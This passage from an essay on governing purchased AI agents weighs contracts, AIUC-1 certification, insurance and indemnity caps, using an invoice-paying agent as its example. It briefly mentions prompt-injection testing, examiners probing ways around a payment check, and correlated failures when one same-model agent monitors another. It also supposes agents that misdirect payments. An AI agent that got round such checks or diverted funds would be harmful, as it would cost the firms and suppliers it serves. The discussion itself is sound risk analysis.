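| The agent emails suppliers' bank details to a stranger | Constraint | No payment makes the details secret again |
| The vendor stops testing new models | Certificate | An examiner can inspect records and interview staff |
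| The agent pays late and the firm owes a penalty | Contract | The loss is small, easy to prove and within the vendor's means |

A three-year certificate could still be valid after the vendor has disbanded the team whose work earned it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work. A contract should therefore require the vendor to report such changes.

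The hardest cases are irreversible harms that no one can define precisely, such as those caused by an agent giving a commander bad advice in a battle. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. For instance, an agent that keeps a memory may behave differently a week after its test even if nobody has updated it.

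Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think that, as methods mature, it will be possible to make narrower claims, such as that the agent stays within a defined mission or cannot break a rule that software enforces. They recommend managing the remaining uncertainty by making someone responsible for it and setting conditions under which test evidence expires. A buyer that can't define the harm it faces may therefore do best to give the agent a narrower job.

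### How the three support one another

A contract can require both a built-in constraint and an examination. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) recommends that governments do this when they buy military AI. Bidders would have to meet some legal requirements to compete, and could score extra points for features such as traceability. The contract would also require the manufacturer to accept repeated legal reviews and make changes the government requests. This approach could influence the design before engineers settle it, when changes are cheapest.

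The invoice firm could write a shorter version. Its contract might require every payment to pass through the account check, an examiner to try to bypass the check twice a year, and the service to log each decision.

The examiner would then try to pay an unlisted account by every route it could find, including the vendor's maintenance tools. This test would provide better evidence than a policy document stating that the check exists. If the examiner finds a way round the check, the firm has proof of a breach before it loses any money.

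If money goes missing, the firm can compare the log with the bank statement. A payment that appears on the statement but not in the log either bypassed the check or was not recorded, and the vendor has broken its promise either way. If the log shows that the check approved the payment, the fault may lie in the account list, which could be the firm's responsibility. The log is more useful because it can provide evidence against either party, not just the vendor.

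AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents that began in 2025, includes several of these steps. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to keep logs for investigating incidents. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, the auditor must review the code, settings and logs of the product in use. The agent must also undergo tests with thousands of hostile prompts, which the Cloud Security Alliance says cover prompt injection and unsafe tool calls.

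### Insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the company behind AIUC-1, also arranges insurance for certified agents. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the price is meant to reflect how safe the system is. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares this to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags.

Insurance can help when a vendor can't pay. Suppose the firm's contract requires the vendor to insure the whole $1.67 million. If the vendor spends $5,500 a year on testing, its average yearly loss is about $305,000, and a sensible insurer would charge at least that much. If it spends $41,000, the average loss is also about $41,000. The vendor could save $264,000 on its premium by spending about $35,500 more on testing. The testing and the premium would still take most of its $100,000 fee, so it would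 probably have to raise its price or spread the cost of testing across several customers.

This works only if the insurer can tell how much testing the vendor does. If every vendor paid the same premium, careful testing would earn no discount, and insured vendors might test less than uninsured ones. The insurer therefore needs a good examination of the vendor's constraints and practices to set the premium.

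ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which gave the insurers information about the risk. The announcement does not report how many tests the agents failed.

Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC's structure creates conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC helps vendors fix gaps before it tests them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself.

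That reply is weaker if someone else pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post from an AI security vendor, cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and earns commission while a partner insurer bears the losses. If so, the partner would have a stronger reason than AIUC to insist on honest tests. AIUC would still suffer if bad results drove its partners away, but the harm would probably be smaller and come later.

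Meanwhile, other insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Ordinary business liability policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 an American body that drafts standard policy wording introduced optional AI exclusions. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes one that removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that could lead to many disputes. For example, if a chatbot drafted safety instructions, an engineer rewrote them and someone was later injured, a court would have to decide whether the injury arose out of generative AI.

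By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. The review counted filings, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, was available to replace the cover.

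These exclusions probably matter little for the invoice firm's stolen payments, because the policies cover injuries and damaged property and would seldom pay for misdirected money. The firm would look to crime or cyber insurance instead. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported that the insurer Beazley had confirmed AI cover in its cyber and technology policies. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* found that some British insurers were writing AI cover into their policies, while American insurers concentrated on exclusions.

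Beazley has also begun to cover voluntary shutdowns of AI systems (Recamara 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). Such cover could make it easier for a firm to stop an agent it suspects is faulty, since the insurer would bear part of the cost of a false alarm.

### Safeguards that fail together

Lyons explains insurers' caution with the example of an AI camera on a production line. A wrongly configured camera can pass thousands of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. A shared cause can also defeat several safeguards at once.

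Suppose two safeguards each fail against 1 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, both fail against 0.01 × 0.01 of attacks, or 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. The rate becomes

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

or about 0.11 per cent. Out of 10,000 attacks, about 11 would get through instead of one. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the rate only to about 0.10 per cent. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would lower it to about 0.06 per cent.

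For AI models, a tenth may be far too low. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents, in which one handed its work to the other, over 18,000 tasks. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks on which either failed. If each failed 1 per cent of the time with that much overlap, both would fail about 0.95 per cent of the time, so using the second agent to check the first would achieve almost nothing.

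Giving one agent a different model reduced the overlap, and choosing that model from a different vendor made no clear further difference. The 90 per cent figure comes from one fairly small model, and the overlap could be smaller for others. A firm that wants a second check on its agent should at least use a different model for the check, but an account list that involves no model would be better.

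Constraints, certificates and contracts look very different from one another, but they can still share causes of failure:

- The account list may be wrong. If a fraudster gets an account added, the monitor approves the payment, an auditor who compares payments with the list finds no fault, and the vendor can say it kept its promise.
- The vendor may falsify its test records. The auditor relies on those records to judge the vendor, and the firm would need them to prove a breach.
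- The vendor may go bankrupt. It would then stop maintaining the software and paying for audits, and it couldn't compensate anyone.
- Everyone may leave out the same component. If the contract copies its definition of "the system" from the certificate, any gap in the certificate's scope becomes a gap in the contract.

The firm can remove some of these causes cheaply. It can keep the account list itself, ask the examiner to sample the bank's records instead of the vendor's, and require insurance from a company that doesn't depend on the vendor.

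### What the safeguards save the invoice firm

Suppose fraudsters try to divert 100 average invoices a year. The firm loses $96,000 if 48 per cent of attempts succeed and $14,000 if 7 per cent do. These rates come from Alhindi's benchmark tests with full and limited access, and nobody has measured them on real invoices.

The $82,000 saving is probably an overestimate, because a payment fraudster needs only the payment function, which the agent has to keep. At the 27 per cent success rate of Alhindi's scripted attacks, the firm would lose $54,000. It would need the account list to block most of the rest.

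An indemnity capped at $100,000 a year would cover any of these losses. But a vendor that paid out $96,000 would keep only $4,000 of its fee, so it would soon raise its price or drop the customer. The constraint makes the indemnity more dependable by lowering the payout to $14,000, which the vendor could afford.

If the agent diverted a month's payments ($1.67 million), the cap would leave the firm with a loss of at least $1.57 million. The cap equals only 1.25 days of payments, so the firm needs to notice a diversion quickly. It could check the day's payments against a separate copy of the account list every evening, which would limit the loss to about $80,000.

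The table combines a year of ordinary diversions with one large failure and assumes the vendor pays up to its cap without dispute.

| Agent's access | Firm notices the large failure after | Total loss | Vendor pays | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every function | A month | $1,766,000 | $100,000 | $1,666,000 |
| Only what it needs | A month | $1,684,000 | $100,000 | $1,584,000 |
| Every function | A day | $176,000 | $100,000 | $76,000 |
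| Only what it needs | A day | $94,000 | $94,000 | $0 |

Faster detection saves the most by far, but only the combination of limited access and daily checks brings the whole loss under the cap.

A certificate can help the firm choose a vendor that is less likely to cause the large failure. Suppose the yearly chance of that failure is 2 per cent with a sound vendor and 10 per cent with an unsound one, and the firm starts out 70 per cent sure that a vendor is sound. If the failure lasts a month, the average yearly loss is about $73,000. A certificate that raises the firm's confidence to 78 per cent reduces this loss by about $11,000. A stricter certificate that raises confidence to 94 per cent, as a pass under Gujarat's reformed audits would have done, reduces the loss by about $32,000. On these figures, the firm could pay up to $21,000 a year more for a vendor with the stricter certificate.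 Daily checks would reduce the value of both certificates, because the large failure would then cost much less.

### Do certificates and indemnities make buyers careless?

One objection to combining safeguards is that a buyer with a certificate and an indemnity may neglect its own limits on the agent. No one appears to have measured whether firms that buy AI agents do this. Firms certified under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme make insurance claims at a lower rate, but this is only weak evidence against the objection. Careful firms may be more likely to get certified, and the certificates cover a firm's own security, not a supplier's.

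In theory, the objection is right about small losses. Suppose a clerk at the firm calls the suppliers behind 200 new accounts a year. At half an hour per account and $50 an hour, this costs $5,000, which is well worth spending if the calls prevent the $14,000 of diversions. With a full indemnity, however, the firm would get the $14,000 back anyway, so it would save $5,000 by not making the calls.

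The contract can correct this by leaving part of the loss with the firm. If the indemnity covered only 60 per cent, the firm would bear $5,600 of the $14,000, and the calls would again be worth making. The vendor could also refuse to pay if the firm had switched off the account check, much as OpenAI withholds some indemnities from customers who disable its safety features.

The cap already leaves the firm with most of the cost of a large loss, including about 94 per cent of a month's diverted payments. That is good reason for a finance director to keep the daily checks, but a director who has seen only the word "indemnity" may not realise how much the firm would bear.
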